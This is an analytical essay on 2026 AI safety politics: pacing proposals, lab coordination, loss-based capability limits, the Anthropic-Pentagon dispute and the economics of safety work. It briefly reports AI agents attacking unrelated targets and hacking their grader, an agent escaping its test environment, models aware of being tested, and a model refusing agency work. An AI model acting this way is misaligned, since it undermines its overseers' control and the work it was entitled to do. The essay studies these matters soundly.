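Amodei published the first essay on 12 September 2026. He wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

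His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
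- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show plenty of misbehaviour to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and testing.

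Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in a post that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same kind of access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). OpenAI copied this promise faster than companies had copied safety frameworks, although Mowshowitz reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That different policy would change what companies release, but it would not address the danger Amodei had described, because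 the models that attacked Hugging Face had never been released.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei but that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

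### The release of Claude Opus 5.5

About ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*, described the release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI after the launch of GPT‑6 Astra. People understandably found this hypocritical.

Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He asked that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they had done so. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before he published this. Releasing the model would have broken his principle if Anthropic had cut testing short to catch up with OpenAI, but the release date alone doesn't show whether it did.

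Hardly any single release could violate what Amodei wrote about pacing, because he named no rate of progress that would be too fast and no minimum time for testing. Anthropic's later six-week training delay, which Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* attributed to work on security and alignment, is better evidence that he meant what he wrote, because the company slowed the development of a future model somewhat to its own disadvantage. The release of Opus 5.5 shows that Anthropic didn't regard pacing as a reason to hold back a finished product while a rival was ahead.

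### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition asking the US government to help the industry slow down. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory.

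Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 10 points and a joint race at 5. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Racing scores higher whether the rival slows (12 against 10) or races (5 against 2), so both race and get 5, although both would prefer 10. A promise to slow down doesn't help unless each company can check that the other is keeping it, which is why the petitioners wanted neutral, government-backed verification, as Fortune (2026) reported.

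The example depends on its numbers, in which most of the benefit of a company's caution goes to other people. If executives thought their own next model was likely to cause a disaster that would also ruin them, slowing alone would be the better choice and there would be no dilemma. Companies can also be somewhat cautious on their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training without waiting for anyone else. But a company probably can't slow down alone for a long time and keep its position, nor can it stop its rivals' models from causing the harm it is trying to prevent.

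Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from joint testing and sharing information even when the public would clearly benefit. An article in Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the most serious case of this problem. It quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The legal doubt is a real reason for companies not to coordinate, but they can also use it as an excuse.

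### What a common limit would measure

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman complained that they were making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

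Developers prefer to measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, where lower is better. They show the model real text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

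Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested this measure on 22 November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting new transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for example by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

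Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses everything the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal index of overall ability:

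| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT‑4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT‑4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thought companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able. A cap on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones helped cause some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining also showed less misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that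 the models' awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret.

Loss figures would also be hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. The later pieces of a word are easy to guess, which lowers the loss per token without making the model smarter, so Anthropic's models would reach a simple per-token limit first. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to object to the measure, but Kaplan's main criticism doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, because his table uses OpenAI's models. Counting computing power has problems too. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

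He would combine loss with measures of how capable a finished model is, how well it evades monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would add outside auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one.

The two companies disagree about who should enforce a limit. Altman and Brockman described standards agreed among developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that they didn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A few hours earlier, in the second essay, Amodei had called for a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps develop its successor. Under either plan, many of the most important decisions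 would come before there was a product to release, so a limit could work well without the public seeing any change to a launch date.

### Does the argument justify any amount of racing?

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to run a "race to the top", and that it draws others into both races. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still set an example, though with less force. If so, the argument doesn't require Anthropic to lead, and a company could accept all five premises while aiming for a close second place.

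Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

The argument would be easier to trust with a stopping rule, and OpenAI's Charter had one. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Yet OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in November 2026, when Anthropic was arguably ahead and both companies were talking about superintelligence. OpenAI could easily avoid ever applying the rule because it was left to judge whether a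 rival was careful enough and close enough.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics also suspect that the warnings are good for business. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, and may make the company look more responsible than its rivals. Quartz read an essay Amodei published in January 2026 partly as a "positioning statement", and Alberto noted that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy before the share sale. Dave Karpf, who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay the sale.

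A harsher charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. Amodei has called for government power to block models that fail independent tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only rich companies could afford the testing, and that restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, would drive customers to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that he tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules he has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. These exemptions answer the complaint about small companies fairly well, but they offer less protection to a well-funded developer of open models, whose product could compete directly with Claude.

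Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't invent his fears for the share sale, though a sincere warning can still sell a product. The charge of safety-washing, or presenting a company as safer than its conduct warrants, is more useful than the charge of insincerity. Outsiders can test it by checking whether Anthropic does what Amodei says it does, without knowing what he believes.

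### Is the danger overstated?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says about AI. Huang accused Amodei of implying that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune countered in a headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

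Sacks's reply to the September essay also raised the downsides of caution. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed whether product liability law is already sufficient, and how much harm an eighteen-month pause would do by delaying cancer treatments. These downsides are real, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also gives them weight. He thinks liability lawsuits are necessary but not enough.

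Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if development slowed. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence than anyone's motives, and it partly supports each side. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without instructions, but Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, so an ordinary company's defences worked against this swarm. Amodei's larger claim, that a later swarm could seize computers across the internet, is a forecast. By September 2027 it will be possible to tell whether AI has become that capable.

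### Distant risks and present harms

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. When thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored existing harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Events in 2026 are consistent with this finding. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun described people angry about data centres and people afraid of runaway AI joining forces after the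 Hugging Face break-in.

The public may be able to worry about both catastrophe and smaller harms, but a safety team has limited staff and computing power. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide falls outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers only much larger harms, so other teams and policies have to deal with it. The survey can't show whether those teams lose staff or computing power when executives worry more about catastrophe.

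### What a company can be held to

Public statements are poor evidence of a company's motives, because an executive who fears disaster and one who wants good publicity could publish the same essay. But they create commitments that other people can check, some much more easily than others.

| Public commitment | What would show that the company had broken it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI will give evaluators employee-like access | An evaluator reports that it couldn't see what employees can see |
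| A leading developer expects to pause if its rivals verifiably do | The rivals pause and it carries on |
| Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe AI can't be built safely | Very little, because the trigger is the company's own belief |
| OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control | Hard to say, because OpenAI hasn't defined the point of surrender |

Anthropic's stated purpose is one of the vaguer commitments. Its prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but repeating the phrase doesn't help a reader determine which model the company ought to hold back.

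Even a clear commitment needs someone to enforce it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Until there is a law, an evaluator who finds that Anthropic or OpenAI has broken a commitment can tell the public if their agreement with the company allows it, but they can't stop a release.

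## Evidence on whether safety work pays

Safety work might earn a company money by attracting customers who want a product they trust and talented people who want a careful employer. It may also save money by preventing some accidents, lawsuits and hostile regulation. Anthropic, which knows far more about its own returns than any outsider, told investors in its September draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. The public evidence is also patchy, and much of the evidence on regulation counts against the claim that safety work pays.

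### Do customers pay for trust?

Surveys of buyers give only loose support to the idea that businesses pay more for a model they can trust. In 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical leaders on which models their companies used. It estimated that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among businesses, with 32% of usage to OpenAI's 25%, and that buyers switched models mainly to get better performance. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its market share estimates deserve some suspicion. The finding on performance is more credible, because an investor in a company known for safety had little reason to invent it.

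Many people also use AI without trusting it. In 2025 Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of those surveyed used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. KPMG sells advice on trustworthy AI and gains if trust looks like a problem, but the result still suggests that a company that earned more trust might not sell much more.

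Customers' actions are better evidence than their survey answers. In early 2026, a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave customers a reason to act.

### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. The company barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It enforced both limits through contract terms and safeguards in the model, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

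In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei refused to drop the limits, partly because he thought today's AI wasn't reliable enough to run weapons without a human. He did not object to military work in general, and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

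The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). He also told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. A day later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

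Anthropic kept a limit on its product even though a very large customer objected and a rival was ready to take its place. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what a safety restriction costs a company. Amodei announced the refusal himself, so we can't tell from this case whether a safety team could have imposed the limit against his wishes.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic sued in March, and its executives gave the court estimates of the damage from the Pentagon blacklisting. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026) lists the estimates.

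| What Anthropic said it could lose | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million a year | 0.8% |
| Public-sector sales, if defence contractors also left | over $500 million in 2026 | 2.6% |
| Sales across the whole business | "multiple billions" in 2026 | 11% or more |

The percentages compare each loss with $18.9 billion, which is four times Anthropic's revenue for the first quarter of 2026. The last percentage is based on reading "multiple" as at least two. The Pentagon's business was worth less than 1% of revenue, so Anthropic could easily afford to lose it. The danger was that other customers might leave because they worked with the Pentagon or feared the government.

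Some customers and partners did pull back from Anthropic. One partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. More than 100 business customers asked what associating with Anthropic might mean for them. Anthropic's executives were trying to persuade a judge that the harm was severe, so they had reason to emphasize the worst case. But individual contracts are harder to exaggerate than a company-wide forecast.

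Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost large numbers of customers over the dispute. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the year to September. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much in total. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute.

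The courts also removed much of the threat. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the designation in March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. The most expensive part of the blacklisting had been Hegseth's order forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to Mondaq, the government conceded during the case that he had no authority to give that order.

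On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the two rulings can coexist. Judge Lin applied a law that requires a hostile motive, such as sabotage, while the appeals court held that the other law requires only a reasonable fear that the product could fail. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) pointed out.

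In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

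### What the refusal gained

Many people sided with Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). That day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to the app-data firm Sensor Tower (Lee, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, 2026).

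That sounds worse for OpenAI than it was. The number of people using the ChatGPT app in the US fell only 2% from the week before. Visits to its website fell 17%, but Lee seems to have compared a Sunday with a Monday, when more people are at work. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The new users' value to Anthropic depends on whether they stayed and paid. The data firm Indagari studied card payments by about 28 million American consumers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that the number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, and that growth continued after a spike in March. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026), using the same firm's data, found that the steepest rise began in late January, and attributed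 the growth to new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute. Claude had also climbed most of the way up the download chart before the final week of February.

Most of the new subscribers chose the $20-a-month plan. At that price, Anthropic would need about 625,000 of them to stay for a year to replace $150 million in Pentagon revenue, and more than eight million to replace $2 billion. It hadn't published its subscriber numbers by June, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had gained enough to cover even the smaller loss.

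*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics had assumed. The case is too unusual to support much of that interpretation. Most customers who dislike a restriction buy from someone else and don't try to blacklist the seller, so an ordinary restriction should cost a company less than this one did. It should also attract fewer new users. Consumers were rewarding a famous stand against an unpopular use of AI, and few people would download an app because its developer spent three more weeks testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

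### The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export restrictions that the US government placed on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 were a separate matter, because Anthropic didn't choose them. The Next Web reported that the government ordered the company to shut down both models over a disputed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide three days after launching it.

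The shutdown is evidence of what a company can lose when a safeguard fails, or when officials believe it has. If one jailbreak can get a company's best product taken off the market, stronger safeguards are worth paying for on commercial grounds alone. But the government was already fighting Anthropic in court, and it might have been more lenient about another company's jailbreak. The Next Web suggested that this clash, too, had helped Claude with consumers. The card data can't show whether it did, because they end in mid-May.

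### Fewer costly incidents

Companies have long justified spending on safety as a way to prevent accidents. Microsoft did so in 2002, when it stopped work on Windows to fix security flaws. The cost of accidents at AI companies is hard to measure from share prices, because Anthropic had no share price until November 2026 and OpenAI still has none.

Alphabet is a rough example. In February 2023 its shares fell by nearly 8% in a day, wiping out about $100 billion of market value, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a telescope. Within about three months the shares were above their earlier price. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just shown off a rival product, so the drop may have given Alphabet as much reason to hurry as to be careful.

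Research also suggests that data breaches lower share prices only briefly. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), by Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, found that companies' shares fell about 0.6% relative to their expected price without the breach around the time it was announced, and that the effect faded within days. But a breach mostly hurts customers, whereas an AI accident that shut down a company's main product would hurt shareholders much more directly.

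In 2026, incidents hurt AI companies most clearly by delaying their work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September after an agent got a message out of its test environment. Better isolation of that environment would have prevented the delay. Such delays are probably the strongest commercial argument for safety work that keeps a company's own agents under control, since the company suffers much of the damage itself.

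### Lawsuits and investigations

In October 2026 Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and that OpenAI told the public it was safe. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values.

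OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* noted that some of the allegations may concern events before that version was introduced. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

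OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits, including claims that ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings. Lawsuits like these can lead a company to change its product before anyone wins. In November 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after several families sued it over harm to their children. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms.

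The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but Anthropic's reputation for safety didn't keep it from being investigated.

Nobody yet knows what a large judgment against an AI company would look like, so people often point to Meta. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (NPR, 2026) reports that Meta agreed during a trial in August 2026 to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that Meta itself put the total at about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. The settlement covers claims that Facebook and Instagram addicted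 children and collected data on those under 13. It doesn't cover AI chatbots, so it's a guide only to what states can extract from a technology company.

Meta could afford the $1.7 billion a year, which was less than 3% of its profits at the previous quarter's rate of about $16 billion a quarter. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford University, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". The required changes may matter more. Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day by default, block their access overnight unless a parent allows it, and give an independent auditor wide access to its information. If its main rivals accept similar terms, the default limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. The states evidently accepted that a company can bear a much tighter restriction when its competitors are under it too.

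The Meta case also shows how legal risk can discourage safety work. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the company's own studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than it admitted publicly. A company that studies a danger and then ignores it creates evidence for anyone who sues it. It can avoid this by fixing the problem or, more cheaply, by not doing the study.

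Claims about deception have a similar weakness. Meta and OpenAI both faced accusations of overstating their products' safety to the public. A company can reduce the risk of such claims by making its product safer or by promising less. Liability for the injury itself gives a company a much better reason to change what it releases, because the company can't avoid that liability by staying silent about safety.

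### Does safety bring easier regulation?

A company with a good safety record might hope that governments will trust it and not intervene. It may also find new laws easier to follow, as when California required safety frameworks and Anthropic already had one.

Anthropic's experience with the federal government has been much worse. In its S-1, the company warned that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. It had already faced such reactions that year. The company also warned that the Pentagon dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts ruled, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

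The two court rulings disagree about what Anthropic was punished for. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. If she is right, Anthropic was punished mainly for arguing in public, and a company that argued less publicly might have kept the same limits with less punishment. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon also limited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which fits her account, although critics doubted that OpenAI's limits were as firm.

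The appeals court thought the dispute was about the contract. Its majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but they held that the Pentagon could still reasonably fear that the model would refuse to work during an operation and that people would die as a result. On this view, the safeguard itself was the defect, and any company that sells to the military would have to weigh that before adding a similar one.

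### Hiring and keeping staff

AI researchers are scarce and can choose where they work, so a company that offends them may lose people it can't replace. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. Losing a strong team could cost the company that much, though a single departure doesn't.

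In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining:

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. This is what we would expect if the safety argument were right, but Anthropic was also growing fast, and its employees owned shares that were rising sharply in value. Google DeepMind did almost as well without making safety nearly as central to its public image. SignalFire is an investor, and its estimates, probably drawn from online career profiles, can't separate these causes.

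Whether Anthropic's employees stay after they can sell their shares will be a better test of whether money motivates them. The Tech Portal reported that ordinary employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and that most shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. After May 2027, many of the company's staff will be rich and free to leave. If they stay at a higher rate than newly rich employees of other companies, money will be a weaker explanation for why they work there.

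Staff have sometimes changed a company's decisions directly. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI weapons. It also describes protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. The protests haven't ended the contract, whose terms prevent the companies from cutting off service because of boycott pressure.

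During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on Google's own model, Fortune reported. That is a small fraction of Google's staff, though it may include people Google would especially want to keep. Such campaigns depend on employees knowing and caring about a decision, which happens much more often with military contracts than with the results of routine safety tests.

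### A break-even example

Suppose a safety team asks Anthropic to delay a model by four weeks. The company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal, or about $5.22 billion per four weeks. Existing models would keep selling during the delay, so this estimate assumes the delay would cost only 5% of that four-week revenue, or about $260 million.

Now suppose that the delay makes a serious accident less likely, and that the accident would cost the company $20 billion, slightly more than Meta's settlement. The delay pays for itself if

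reduction in the chance of an accident × loss from the accident > cost of the delay.

Dividing $0.26 billion by $20 billion gives 1.3%. The delay is therefore a good investment for the company if it cuts the chance of the accident by more than 1.3 percentage points, for instance from 3% to 1.5%.

The same accident might cost society as a whole $200 billion, a sum within the range that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats as severe. From society's point of view, a reduction of just 0.13 points is enough. The thresholds rise in proportion if the delay costs more:

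| Share of four weeks' revenue lost | Cost of delay | Break-even for the company | Break-even for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.26 billion | 1.3 points | 0.13 points |
| 20% | $1.04 billion | 5.2 points | 0.52 points |
| 50% | $2.61 billion | 13 points | 1.3 points |

In the top row, a delay that cut the chance by 0.5 percentage points would save the company an expected $0.1 billion but cost it $0.26 billion. A company that cared only about profit would therefore release the model on time. But the delay would save society an expected $1 billion, so safety staff would be right to recommend it in the public interest.

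All of these figures except the revenue are assumptions. Lost revenue overstates the cost if the company also saves on computing, and understates it if customers move to a rival and never return. A bigger problem is that nobody can measure the chance of a rare accident to within one percentage point, so an executive who wants to launch can nearly always find a reasonable-sounding estimate that supports launching.

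### Harm beyond what a company can pay

This gap exists partly because shareholders' losses are limited. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which calls a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Such a company takes too little care, and may also take up risky activities it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

On paper, Anthropic isn't in that position. It had ample cash, and its shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so in principle it could sell new shares to pay a $200 billion judgment. But those shares are valuable because investors expect enormous future sales, and a disaster could suddenly destroy that expectation. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money was left.

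In the break-even example, most of the gap between $20 billion and $200 billion would have other causes. Some victims might be unable to prove which company's model had harmed them, or the law might not recognise their losses. Others would settle, after years in court, for a fraction of what they had lost. Better laws could fix some of these problems, but they can't make a company pay money it doesn't have.

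### What could narrow the gap

Liability can give a company more reason to delay a release than the simple example suggests, depending on the rule. Suppose the delay cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.5%, and the company could be made to pay at most $20 billion. If it must pay for every accident, the delay saves it 0.5% of $20 billion, or $0.1 billion, which is less than the $0.26 billion the delay costs. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing. If courts consider the delay part of reasonable care, skipping it exposes the company to the full 2% chance of paying $20 billion, an expected cost of $0.4 billion. The company then delays the release, even though it could never pay for all the harm. Shavell made this point about negligence in general. The rule has this effect only if courts can tell what reasonable care is, which is difficult in a field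 where the tests change every few months.

Insurers could encourage safety work by charging careless companies more. But companies that can't pay for a disaster have little reason to buy full cover, because much of the premium would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers, but Anthropic has warned that the largest accidents may exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

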